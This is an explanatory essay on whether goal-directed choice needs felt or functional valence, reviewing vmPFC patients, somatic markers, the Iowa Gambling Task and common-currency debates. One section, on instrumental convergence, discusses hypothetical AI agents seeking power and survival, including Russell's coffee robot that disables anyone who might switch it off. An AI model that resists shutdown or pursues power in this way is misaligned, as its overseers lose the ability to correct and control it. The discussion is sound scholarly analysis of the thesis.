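# Does goal-directed choice require valenced motivation, and what does the answer imply for instrumental convergence?

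## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

People and many other animals choose actions partly because they expect them to bring results they want. Philosophers have long disputed whether such choice depends on feeling. David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, traces the dispute to David Hume, who suggested that motivation requires "passions", and to Immanuel Kant, who wrote that rational beings without pleasure and displeasure would know all objects and be moved by none of them. Neurologists took up the question when they met patients whose brain injuries seemed to separate thinking from choosing. It now also matters to artificial intelligence research, because some forecasts of how capable machines will behave depend on assumptions about what moves an agent to act.

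One of those patients, known as EVR, had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. His basic intellectual abilities seemed intact. Yet he could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus, seating plans and management and still be unable to choose one, and he lost all his savings in a business partnership that his family and friends had warned him against. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) retells his case. Other patients hardly act at all. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide who survived a heroin overdose with damage deep in both halves of the brain. Left alone, he neither spoke nor began any activity. When doctors questioned him, he reported complete mental emptiness and no feelings. Outside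 prompting can lift this condition for a while, and LD could raise his faint voice when someone asked him to.

Such cases do not clearly support the conclusion, which some researchers draw, that reasoning without feeling cannot move an agent. LD also had lasting trouble with memory and planning, although a few patients with the same syndrome do not. Most people with vmPFC damage do not share EVR's indecision. In the group studies that Messimeris and colleagues review, they decide readily enough, and any inconsistencies in their choices are small. Neither case shows whether the injury removed feeling, an unfelt process with the same function, or a simpler mechanism for starting action.

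### Goal-directed choice, habit and reflex

Goal-directed choice means choosing an action because of the outcome the agent expects and how much that outcome is currently worth to the agent. Suppose someone makes coffee before an early meeting because they expect it to wake them and they want to be awake. This action is goal-directed, and they won't make the coffee if they learn that the tin holds decaf, or that the meeting is off and they can go back to bed. They are acting from habit if being in the kitchen at seven o'clock prompts them to make coffee, and would do so even on a day when coffee made them ill. If they touch the hot kettle and their hand jerks back, that is a reflex, an inborn response to a fixed class of stimuli.

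The decaf and the cancelled meeting correspond to two criteria that experimenters use. According to Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, behaviour is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of the link between an action and its consequences, and if the agent wants the outcome at the moment of choice. Experimenters usually test the second criterion with outcome devaluation. They make one outcome less valuable to the subject, for instance by feeding the subject that food until they refuse more, and then see whether the subject stops working for it. Long repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits, so the same action can pass this test early and fail it later. Someone who first made coffee because they wanted it may end up making it out of habit, even when they don't want it.

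These criteria don't settle what wanting consists of. Dolan and Dayan describe goal-directed control as a search through a tree of possible futures. The search requires only the situations an agent might be in, the actions open to it, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and a utility for each situation, which is a number for its immediate worth. Utilities change with need, so water is worth more to a thirsty animal. The theory doesn't specify where a creature gets these numbers or whether having them feels like anything. Pleasure might supply them in humans, but it is disputed whether something else could.

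Affect could be necessary for one part of the choice and play no role in the rest, so it helps to consider the parts separately. The person making coffee has to value outcomes (being awake is good, being drowsy in a meeting is bad) and update those values when things change. They also have to compare options that may have little in common, such as coffee, a cold shower and ten more minutes of sleep, and then get up and start. Messimeris and colleagues sort the brain's value signals into three kinds that roughly match the first three steps, namely the value experienced when a reward arrives, the value anticipated from past rewards, and the value used to decide between options. Starting to act is a separate step. Some people with brain injuries know what they want to do and can talk about their plans but lack the drive to begin, a condition that *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems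 After Acquired Brain Injury* calls adynamia. A finding that some injury "impairs decision-making" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which step failed.

### Valence, affect and motivation

Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state. Affect is the class of states that have valence. It includes emotions, moods, pains and pleasures, as well as hunger, boredom, mental effort and the enjoyment of a joke.

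In *On Valence*, Peter Carruthers (2023) separates the valence of an affective state from its other parts. Suppose someone meets a bear in the forest. The brain appraises the bear as a threat, and that appraisal causes a racing heart, an urge to run or freeze, and the unpleasantness of fear. On this account, the unpleasantness does not cause the urge. If that is right, the fact that frightened people run away is weak evidence that the unpleasantness of fear makes them run.

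Motivation is whatever inclines an agent to act, whether or not it involves feeling. Chalmers points out that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure, and that neuroscientists distinguish wanting, a reward's influence on behaviour, from liking, the pleasure taken in it. Anyone who holds that motivation depends on affect has to argue that it does.

Functional valence is a state that plays the causal role of pleasantness or unpleasantness, whether or not anyone feels it. The concept is useful even for humans, because valence may operate outside awareness. Carruthers argues that valence helps determine which unconscious states receive attention and so become conscious, which means it must operate before they become conscious. The concept also lets investigators look for this causal role in a machine without first settling whether the machine is conscious.

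Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, gives the fullest recent account of the role valenced states play. A valenced state is a passing episode, like the pain of a stubbed toe, rather than a stored belief that stubbing a toe is bad. It is positive or negative to some degree. It pushes the subject towards more of something or less of it, and can itself become a target of action, as when someone takes a painkiller without treating the injury. In people and animals, moods and emotions also affect attention, memory and how they interpret ambiguous situations.

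Many theorists add that valence serves as a common currency, a single scale on which an agent compares unlike options. Williams treats this as only a hint of valence, since a brain or a program might compare options on a scale that has nothing to do with pleasure. A chess player, for example, can keep track of who is winning without being pleased or upset about it. If every internal scale of value counted as functional valence, the claim that choice requires functional valence would be close to true by definition, and we could not learn from it whether choice needs anything like feeling.

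### Three claims about what choice requires

The felt-valence claim holds that goal-directed choice requires consciously felt pleasantness or unpleasantness. *The affective gradient hypothesis*, by the psychologist Amitai Shenhav, presents the strongest related modern view, that "affect is the only form of value that drives actions", where affect means feeling. An agent that met both of Dolan and Dayan's criteria without feeling anything good or bad would refute the felt-valence claim. Such an agent would be hard to recognise, because Shenhav counts very brief and nearly neutral feelings as affect, so a subject who reports feeling nothing may still have felt something slight. Experiments on learning from stimuli that people do not consciously notice provide some evidence against the claim, though an unnoticed stimulus can still cause a noticeable feeling.

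The functional-valence claim holds that goal-directed choice requires functional valence, whether or not it is consciously felt. A system would count against this claim if it reordered its options when their worth changed, acted on the new order, and contained no state with the rest of the role that Williams describes. A patient who had lost every bodily, behavioural and reported sign of pleasure and displeasure, but still passed a devaluation test, would count against it almost as much.

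According to the ranking claim, goal-directed choice requires only an internal ordering of outcomes that guides action. An economist can fit a utility scale to anyone whose choices are consistent enough, but that scale summarises the choices without causing them. Williams, following earlier work by Sripada, calls such a scale preference-reflecting and contrasts it with a preference-generating one, which is inside the agent and produces the choices. The ranking claim concerns the second kind. Such an ordering may turn out to be unnecessary, if some agent passes the tests for goal-directed choice without one. More importantly, it may not be enough. This would be the case if people kept a working order of preference, still connected to the machinery of action, but could not choose until something affect-like returned. Adynamia looks a little like this, but it counts against the ranking claim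 only if the missing drive is a kind of affect, and it may be something much simpler.

Any of these claims can be about human beings or about agents in general, and writers do not always make clear which they mean. The claim that humans in fact choose by way of feelings concerns one species with one evolutionary history, while the claim that any agent must do so also covers octopuses, aliens and software. A hundred patients who lose their feelings and then choose badly would support the human claim but barely affect the general one, because a brain built to choose through feeling may well break down without it even if other designs would manage. A single clear case of goal-directed choice without affect, in a person or a machine, would refute the general claim. Functional valence raises a similar difficulty, which Williams calls a specificity problem, because nobody has shown which parts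 of valence's role in humans are essential to it and which are incidental to the human case.

### Why instrumental convergence depends on the answer

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals (goals they value for their own sake) tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known statement in 2012. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) repeats the stock illustration that you cannot fetch the coffee if you are dead. The same is true of making paperclips, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay in existence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents will therefore pursue it. Bostrom's statement combines the two, but the second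 is harder to establish. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, yet he does not rob banks, because other things matter to him too.

Whether the thesis applies to a machine without feelings depends on what pursuing a goal requires. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a coffee-fetching robot that disables anyone who might switch it off, and said the argument needs "no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct". Yann LeCun, also a computer scientist, replied that the robot's interest in surviving would vanish once it had delivered the coffee. His objection concerns the scope of the goal and doesn't dispute Russell's point about emotions. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says that any sufficiently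 intelligent agent able to form subgoals will work out that it needs to survive. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo offers a more direct challenge, answering that a system could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, one that must keep itself going and can fail.

If the general felt-valence claim is true, a machine that feels nothing makes no goal-directed choices, so it has no final goals that could lead it to desire power. It might still do damage, but the instrumental convergence argument would not apply to it. If the functional-valence claim is true, whether the argument applies depends on whether the system has states that work like pleasure and displeasure. If a ranking is enough, the argument can still apply to a machine that feels nothing. Tarsney's formal version of the thesis, for example, represents an agent's final goals by a ranking of outcomes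 and doesn't include feelings. Thorstad's doubts about inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful would remain, but they don't concern affect.

### How a language model is trained

The machines most often at issue are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a program has the model predict each next word or fragment of a word in a vast body of text. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would have given the correct fragments a higher probability. Much of the training text is by and about people with feelings. Predicting what a frightened character will say is easier for a model that represents fear, so we should expect a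 trained model to contain representations of emotions whether or not it has any of its own.

Pre-training produces a program that can continue almost any text in almost any voice. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. They first train it on examples of the conversations they want. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, the answers are scored, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. On one view that Williams discusses, post-training refines a single character, the assistant, out of the many that the model learned to portray in pre-training.

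Engineers call the score a reward, which can cause confusion. According to Carruthers, valence drives some of the learning in animals. When an outcome is more pleasant than expected, an error signal raises the value the animal attaches to outcomes of that sort. A language model's reward is a number that the training program uses to change the model's weights, and the model need not enjoy or even represent it for this to happen. Training could still build a scale of value inside the model if having one helped to produce answers that scored well. Researchers look for such a scale in the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular text, because the scale would have to appear there.

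## The case that pleasantness and unpleasantness drive every choice

When no habit or rule settles a choice, people often imagine each option and notice how they feel about it. Carruthers bases a theory of intuitive decision-making on this experience, and Shenhav extends a similar idea to all motivated action. Carruthers thinks that valence can influence a choice without being conscious, so his theory supports the functional-valence claim, at least for humans and other animals. Shenhav's hypothesis supports the felt-valence claim because it concerns affect that is felt.

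### One decision, step by step

Suppose someone wakes up and can either get up to make coffee or sleep for ten more minutes. In Carruthers's model, they first imagine what each option would bring, such as a clear head in the meeting or a little longer in a warm bed. Their brain appraises the imagined events much as it would appraise real ones, using what it has learned on other mornings and the body's current state. Each appraisal produces some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which attaches to the imagined event. Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that desire consists of this combination, so that wanting coffee is representing having it as pleasant.

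The brain then combines these valences with the likelihood of each outcome (the coffee may have run out) and the effort involved. Effort counts as negative valence, so the prospect of a cold kitchen weighs against getting the coffee. Unless an existing goal interferes, the person forms an intention to act on the option with the highest overall valence, and that intention gets them out of bed.

In Carruthers's summary of the neuroscience, which he admits is simplified, the orbitofrontal cortex represents the value of outcomes. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex combines that value with how likely the outcome is and how much effort it takes, and other frontal regions settle the competition between options. He doesn't restrict the model to humans, because some birds can plan several steps ahead even when the objects they need are out of sight.

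Carruthers separates valence from the urge to act. The noise of an alarm clock is unpleasant and also prepares the arm to hit the clock, and the arm will move unless something inhibits it. Experiments that time people's movements towards and away from pleasant and unpleasant stimuli suggest that this preparation is automatic. The urge is tied to a particular movement and can't easily be weighed against the chance of being late for work. Carruthers therefore gives the direct role in decisions to valence, which can be weighed in this way. The urge affects decisions only indirectly, because holding it back takes effort, which is unpleasant. Separating the two also helps him explain the split between wanting and liking, in which an animal works for a reward without enjoying it.

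A good deal of motivated behaviour therefore doesn't need valence. Someone who hits the alarm clock before thinking about it, for example, acts on an appraisal and an urge. Carruthers's theory is about decisions, and he says valence plays a role in nearly all of them. He also thinks some valence is unfelt, such as the reward signal that sugar and fat send from the gut to regions deep in the brain.

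### Affect as the only value

Most theories of decision-making include a "cold" estimate of value that is separate from feelings, though feelings may influence it, result from it or compete with it. Shenhav asks where this estimate comes from and how the brain weighs it against feelings, and he proposes explaining decisions without it.

According to his affective gradient hypothesis, every situation a person can bring to mind has affective features, mainly how pleasant and how arousing it is. The situation may be present, remembered or imagined, and may come to mind unprompted or through deliberate search. A person can have several situations in mind at once, and those that seem likely, close or vivid count for more.

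Shenhav gives the example of a researcher with a grant deadline, who can imagine the relief of submitting the application and the misery of missing the deadline. They are also getting hungry, and an email has just arrived. Each thing they could do next would make some of these states more likely and others less likely. Writing brings submission closer, opening the email ends the uncertainty about what it says, and lunch ends the hunger. These relations between possible actions and expected feelings make up the gradient, which the researcher follows towards better feelings and away from worse ones. Winning the grant would feel better than submitting the application, but it may have less influence on what they do this afternoon because it is remote and uncertain.

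The hypothesis is attractive partly because it explains where goals come from. Suppose a volunteer in an experiment has to say which of two shapes is larger. Standard models assume that the volunteer has the goal of answering correctly, but don't explain why the volunteer doesn't press buttons at random or walk out. Shenhav's answer is that doing badly, or being seen to do badly, would feel bad. On this view, a goal is a pattern in what someone's expected feelings lead them to do, and those feelings are enough to rank one goal above another.

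Shenhav's article is a theoretical proposal and reports no new experiment, so his evidence comes from earlier research. In several studies, people's feelings about outcomes predicted their choices better than the objective size of the rewards did. This supports his view less than it seems to, because nearly every decision theorist already agrees that subjective worth differs from objective size. The relevant rival view is that people choose using an estimate of subjective value that involves no feeling. If feelings merely reflected such an estimate, they would also predict choices better than the amount of money at stake. Shenhav describes this rival view, but the studies don't rule it out.

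Shenhav predicts that if deliberate planning and automatic reactions both run on affect, thinking about the same outcome should produce overlapping patterns of brain activity whether a cue brings it to mind or the person works towards it by reasoning. Expected affect should also determine whether someone makes a decision and how carefully they make it. Someone torn between wanting a dessert and fearing weight gain should follow the stronger and more vivid feeling. Confirming all these predictions would show that affect is sufficient to explain motivated behaviour, but the felt-valence claim needs affect to be necessary. Shenhav leaves open how much motivated behaviour could continue without it.

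### What pleasantness might be

Carruthers thinks pleasure represents its object as good and displeasure represents its object as bad. A creature doesn't need the concept of goodness for this, just as someone can see that one crowd is bigger than another without counting. Strictly, these states track adaptive value, meaning what has tended to help or harm the creature and its ancestors, along with whatever the creature has learned to associate with those things.

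Barlassina (2020) argues in *Beyond good and bad* that valence is a command. On this theory, a pleasant experience has the content "Get more of me!" and an unpleasant one "Get less of me!", where "me" refers to that type of experience. Barlassina and Carruthers agree that people choose between pizza and pasta by imagining each and comparing the resulting valences. But Carruthers thinks the diner imagines the pizza and represents it as good, whereas Barlassina thinks the diner imagines *tasting* the pizza, and the imagined taste comes with a command to get more experiences like it.

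Barlassina argues from cases in which something seems good but doesn't feel good. In one, villagers cheer a general and a saint who have saved them from bandits. Both feel proud, and their pride presents what they did as good. The general enjoys the feeling, but the saint finds it unpleasant because she thinks she should be humble. Carruthers replies that the saint makes two appraisals, one of her deeds and a very negative one of her own pride. Barlassina had anticipated a similar reply and objected that the saint should then have mixed feelings, whereas she feels no pleasure at all, but it is hard to establish what an imaginary person feels.

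The empirical arguments favour Carruthers. People often can't help looking at a gruesome accident. A command to have less of that experience should make them look away, whereas a representation of something bad might well hold their attention, because bad things are worth knowing about. Commands should also involve the brain areas that plan actions or maintain goals, but valence signals appear mainly in other regions, such as the orbitofrontal cortex, the ventral striatum and the amygdala. Barlassina cites the finding that people's current hunger affects which foods they choose for later, as if they were simulating eating with a system that is already hungry. Carruthers can explain this too, because in his theory the appraisal of food takes the body's state into account.

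Barlassina also concedes that people can act on desires that have no valence. Someone watching a boring film at home, he says, might form a desire for water that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and go to the kitchen because of it. If the desire were unpleasant, it would have more force, perhaps enough to pull them away from a film they were enjoying. If he is right, valence strengthens some desires, but people can make goal-directed choices without it. Carruthers would deny that such desires exist, because he thinks valence is part of what a desire is.

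The two theories set different requirements for machines, though neither philosopher is writing about them. On Carruthers's theory, a signal represents value if it has its role in choice and learning because it carries information about value. Training could produce something similar in a program by preserving a graded internal signal because it tracked how well things were going. The program wouldn't need to have experiences. Adaptive value in the biological sense doesn't apply to a program, so we would have to accept success in training as a substitute. Barlassina's theory is harder for a machine to satisfy, because the command it describes refers to an experience. An unfelt counterpart would be a state that leads the system to prolong or end states of its own type. An engineer could build one, but an ordinary estimate of who is winning at chess would not qualify. That estimate comes much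 closer to satisfying Carruthers's theory, which makes his theory a weak guide to whether a machine has anything like pleasure.

### The argument from a common currency

Many researchers who think that valence drives choice also rely on an argument from trade-offs. People weigh food against money, money against safety, and safety against the good opinion of their friends. To do this, they seem to need a single scale for comparing all these things, and pleasantness is an obvious candidate.

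Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, gives the fullest recent defence of the scale. His common currency has to represent how much better one option is than another, not only their order. A ranking might put coffee first, sleep second and a cold shower third. A currency would also show that coffee and sleep are close and the shower is far behind. This extra information is useful when outcomes are uncertain, because the order alone can't settle whether an even chance of coffee or a cold shower is better than guaranteed sleep.

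One of Sripada's arguments is that, without a common scale, an animal that trades food against safety would need a rule for each combination of an amount of food and a degree of danger, and new rules whenever one of the foods stopped being nourishing. He also cites brain imaging showing that activity in the ventral striatum and the vmPFC rises with the expected value of many kinds of goods, including food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. This activity also predicts the rates at which people exchange one kind for another.

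Sripada's distinctions make it clearer what such evidence supports. A *formal* currency, the kind of scale economists use, only summarises someone's choices, while a *mechanistic* currency helps to produce them. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, illustrate the formal kind with Milton Friedman's skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry, though he hasn't. The distinction helps Sripada with inconsistent choices. These are a problem for a formal scale, which exists only if preferences obey certain axioms, but a mechanism can still produce them by assigning values that shift with the context.

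He also distinguishes between using a currency to decide and using it only to learn. An agent that uses it to decide compares the values of its options at the moment of choice. An agent that uses it only to learn adjusts its tendencies to act according to those values, and later acts on the tendencies without consulting the values again.

Evidence for a common currency isn't yet evidence for valence, since the scale could resemble the chess player's unemotional sense of who is winning. Sripada defines value by its effect on decisions and leaves aside its connections with pleasure and pain, though he thinks it likely that these are rich. The imaging studies show that activity in certain regions follows the worth of options as people's choices reveal it, but we would expect this whether the activity was pleasure, an unfelt estimate or a mixture. An argument from a common currency to valence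 has to show that nothing else could serve as the scale, or at least that nothing else does in humans.

*Positive Valence Functions as a Common Currency for Affective Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 220 and 388 university students, of choices between different positive emotions evoked by short video clips. A model that treated pleasantness as the same thing across emotions explained the choices best, and pleasantness predicted them better than a liking for particular emotions did. But pleasantness is most likely to matter when people are choosing which pleasant feeling to have, so these studies are weak evidence about other choices, such as choosing a pension. Barlassina also cites a finding that paracetamol dulls people's responses to both pleasantness and unpleasantness, which suggests that the two share some mechanisms.

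It is also possible to hold that affect drives every motivated action without holding that a common currency is necessary. Shenhav takes this view because he thinks many feelings can influence actions directly and in parallel. An argument against the common currency therefore threatens Carruthers's theory more than Shenhav's hypothesis.

### Choosing without computed values

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain routinely computes values. They point out that choosing between an orange and a car rarely takes any calculation. A very thirsty person takes the orange, and someone who has to travel takes the car. In harder cases, people often use shortcuts. With the priority heuristic, for example, they compare options on one dimension and move on to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. A person who chooses a flat this way may never estimate any flat's overall worth.

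Hayden and Niv also question the neural evidence. In one early experiment, neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These responses look more like a record of which option the monkey prefers than a measure of value on a fixed scale. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value, they should respond to a new combination of two 0.05 ml offers of juice much as they respond to a single 0.10 ml offer. As of 2021, the two researchers knew of nobody who had tried this.

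Their alternative is that people and animals learn directly what to do. For example, an animal might have four possible actions, which yield one, two, three and three drops of juice. If it learns by adjusting only its tendencies to act, it may end up always taking the third action. Its tendencies would then be 0, 0, 1 and 0, and nobody could tell from them that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

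An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv describe, suggests that people sometimes learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the one that sometimes lost, although the other sometimes won. This makes sense if they had learned to prefer one option and avoid the other within each pair. The result is a problem for an absolute scale of value but not necessarily for valence. Avoiding a loss can be pleasant when it is better than expected, so the participants may have been choosing the option that had felt better at the time.

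Sripada replies that the learning still depends on value. The method strengthens or weakens a tendency according to the total reward that follows, which combines different rewards, such as food and safety, on one scale. He makes a related point about brain systems whose outputs can't be compared directly. A planning system might value option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a system of learned tendencies simply favours B. The brain can't compare 12 with a tendency, but it can estimate which system is worth following from how accurate, fast and demanding each has been. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found that people rely more on planning when accuracy earns a bigger reward, but only if planning makes them more accurate. Sripada says people learn which shortcuts to use in much the same way.

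This is a good defence of the common currency, but it doesn't show that valence drives every choice. Carruthers and Shenhav both describe an affective response that an imagined outcome evokes as a person decides. If the person used the scale last month, during learning, they may have no such response when they decide today. Sripada accepts that people who use a shortcut are not choosing directly by the overall value of their options.

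Shortcuts are a more serious problem for the valence theories than stored tendencies are. An animal that acts only on stored tendencies will usually keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, at least until it has learned otherwise, so it will fail the outcome devaluation test. Its behaviour is closer to habit than to goal-directed choice. In the shortcut example, the thirsty person who takes the orange has considered what it would do for them and whether they need it, and would choose differently if they weren't thirsty. If they did this without any affective response, the functional-valence claim is false. But Hayden and Niv haven't shown that there was no affective response, since thirst is itself an affective state and may be what made the orange's juice relevant.

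### Options with no common measure

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that in many everyday choices no common scale exists. In their example, a university must choose between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. The selectors can say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But according to Walasek and Brown, there is no further quantity, such as academic quality, that they could use to judge whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

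If so, selectors can use only the order of the candidates on each measure, and choosing by order alone can go wrong. Walasek and Brown illustrate this with three flats, ranked here from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Flat 1 beats Flat 2 on location and size, Flat 2 beats Flat 3 on location and rent, and Flat 3 beats Flat 1 on rent and size. Someone who always prefers the flat that wins on more counts will prefer Flat 1 to Flat 2, Flat 2 to Flat 3, and Flat 3 to Flat 1. People's preferences are sometimes circular in this way, or reverse when another option appears. People are also poor at putting prices on things like pain. In one set of experiments, the amount they paid for relief depended strongly on how much money they had been given. Walasek and Brown take such findings as signs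 that there is no common scale, though they acknowledge that its absence is hard to prove.

A scale that shifts with context would explain many of the same findings, and Sripada's distinction between formal and mechanistic currencies allows for one. Walasek and Brown's theory also has an important gap, because someone who can't trade research against teaching must still decide which to consider first, and no higher value settles the order. They suggest that goals, motives and current states influence which value matters, as when a thirsty person prefers a sorbet to a bag of chips. Affect could easily have this influence. Shenhav welcomes their doubts about a common currency because, in his hypothesis, the most salient feelings at the time determine what someone does.

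### Experience against description

Another challenge comes from choices between an option people know from experience and one they know from a description. *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making*, a post about the research, gives the example of choosing between a new film by a favourite director and a well-reviewed film by someone unknown. If all values end up on one scale, their source shouldn't matter.

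How people learn an option's value seems to affect how much weight they give it. In *Experiential values are underweighted in decisions involving symbolic options*, Garcia, Lebreton and colleagues (2023) ran nine experiments in which people learned by trial and error what some options were worth, then chose between these and lotteries whose odds they could see. The participants largely neglected what they had learned, even when this cost them money. Insufficient learning did not explain the result.

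One possible reason is that people had learned what to do rather than what each option was worth, as Hayden and Niv would suggest. Pioger, Garcia and Palminteri (2025) tested this in *Experiential value neglect is robust to changes in learning architecture*, which reports three further experiments with 100 participants each. People learned about eight abstract symbols that each won or lost a point with a certain probability. They then chose between a symbol and a pie chart showing the odds of winning, or between two symbols. From these choices the researchers estimated the slope relating the value people gave each symbol to its true value. A slope of one meant that people's values followed the true values exactly, and a slope near zero meant that people ignored the true values.

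When the symbols had always appeared in the same pairs during learning, the slope was lower for choices between a symbol and a pie chart than for choices between two symbols (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.30). The difference was about the same (0.18 to 0.32) in another condition where participants saw the symbols in every possible pairing, which should encourage them to learn a separate value for each symbol. It also persisted when the researchers presented the outcomes during learning as pie charts, so that both kinds of option had the same format.

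Pioger and colleagues conclude that people may neglect experience because retrieving it from memory takes effort, while the pie chart is in front of them. They present the results as a further challenge to the common currency, but this explanation weakens the challenge because defenders of the currency already include effort among the downsides that people weigh. Someone who could remember a symbol's value, but decided it wasn't worth the effort, might be using a common scale to decide.

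The results don't count clearly for or against valence either. The experimenters inferred value from choices about points, and did not report how the participants felt about the options. Shenhav could say that a visible pie chart evokes a more vivid expectation than a half-remembered symbol and so has more influence. If people had neglected the pie charts instead, he could have said that wins they had experienced were more vivid than printed odds. To test his hypothesis, researchers would have to measure affect separately from choice, or reduce affect and see whether people could still choose. Damage to the vmPFC seemed to offer the second kind of test, and Antonio Damasio developed his theory of somatic markers by studying patients with that damage.

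## The somatic marker hypothesis and the gambling task

EVR, the man who could spend hours choosing a restaurant, gave Damasio the idea for his theory. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, retells EVR's history. He was 35, married with two children, and chief accountant at a home-building firm when doctors diagnosed a brain tumour. Surgeons removed the tumour along with the vmPFC on both sides of his brain. He returned to work within months. He then went into business with a man the company had fired, lost his savings and went bankrupt. After that, one employer after another dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and a month after the divorce he married again, against his relatives' advice. The second marriage lasted two years. He needed two hours to get ready in the morning, and he would not part with dead houseplants, six broken fans or five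 broken television sets.

EVR scored normally or well above average on tests of intelligence and memory, and he gave sensible answers to moral and social problems. In *The Somatic Marker Hypothesis and the Possible Functions of the Prefrontal Cortex* (1996), Damasio writes that patients like EVR (whom he calls Elliot in his popular writing) showed and felt little emotion in situations that would normally provoke it. Since no other impairment accounted for their bad decisions, he suspected that the loss of emotion did.

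An early experiment seemed to support him. When people are aroused they sweat slightly, and their skin conducts electricity better. Patients with vmPFC damage had normal skin responses to loud noises and deep breaths but, unlike other people, did not respond to pictures of mutilated bodies or social disasters. But Linquist and Bartol point out in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers* that when the patients described the pictures aloud, their skin responses matched everyone else's. So the damage had made the bodily response to emotional material depend on how the material reached the patient, rather than abolishing it.

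### How a somatic marker works

Suppose someone lent money to a charming colleague and never got it back. When they realised the money was gone, their stomach tightened and their heart sped up. On Damasio's theory, the vmPFC recorded only a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. Other parts of the cortex hold the facts about the loan, and the brain can recreate the bodily state when it needs to.

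Years later a charming neighbour proposes a business partnership. The person recalls relevant facts and imagines how the partnership might turn out. These thoughts activate the link in the vmPFC, which prompts the amygdala and other regions to bring back the old bodily state. This can happen in two ways. In what Damasio calls the body loop, the stomach tightens and the brain senses the change. In the "as if" loop, the vmPFC signals directly to the brain areas that represent the body, and these take on the pattern they would have if the stomach had tightened. Damasio believes that the body loop came first, in evolution and in each person's development, and that adults may use the "as if" loop more often.

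Either way, the bodily pattern accompanies the imagined partnership and marks it as bad. The pattern works as an alarm if the person notices it, but it can bias their thinking even if they don't, perhaps by changing the release of a chemical such as dopamine. A marker can also be positive, and it can keep an option in mind by strengthening attention and working memory.

Damasio argues that markers are useful because most personal decisions involve too many options and uncertain outcomes to reason through. A bad feeling about the neighbour rules out the partnership, leaving the person fewer options to weigh. Without markers, the options look much alike, and the person has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and may overlook past experience. Damasio considers random or impulsive choice a related pattern of deciding without markers.

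None of this amounts to the felt-valence claim. Damasio says that many daily decisions proceed without feelings, because the bodily state or its substitute goes unnoticed. A marker is closer to functional valence, since it is positive or negative, steers the person towards or away from an option, and directs attention. It is less clear whether he thinks choice *requires* markers. In the 1996 article they assist reasoning, which can still proceed without them, though poorly.

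### Four decks of cards

Laboratory tests didn't detect the troubles that were obvious in EVR's life, so Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa designed one to detect them. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and four identical-looking decks of cards. The player turns over one card at a time from any deck, trying to win as much as possible, and doesn't know that the game will end after 100 cards. Every card wins something, and some also carry a penalty.

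| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Penalties in ten cards | five, of $150 to $350 | one, of $1,250 | five, of $25 to $75 | one, of $250 |
| Total penalties in ten cards | $1,250 | $1,250 | $250 | $250 |
| Net result of ten cards | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B are bad and decks C and D are good, but they don't look that way at first. The first eight cards of deck B win $800 with no penalty. The ninth wins another $100 but carries a $1,250 penalty, which leaves the player $350 down on that deck.

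The first study, in 1994, compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had vmPFC damage. Both groups first tried all the decks and leaned towards A and B. The healthy players came to prefer C and D, on average between the 20th and 40th cards, and finished ahead. The patients kept choosing mainly from A and B until they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. EVR took the test several times and never improved.

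The patients might simply have been greedy for large wins or indifferent to penalties. To check, the Iowa group built a version in which every card carried a penalty and the rewards came unpredictably. The good decks had larger penalties than the bad ones, but their rewards more than made up for them. *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), reports that the patients did badly on this version too. The Iowa group concluded that they were insensitive to future consequences, whether rewards or penalties, and called this "myopia for the future".

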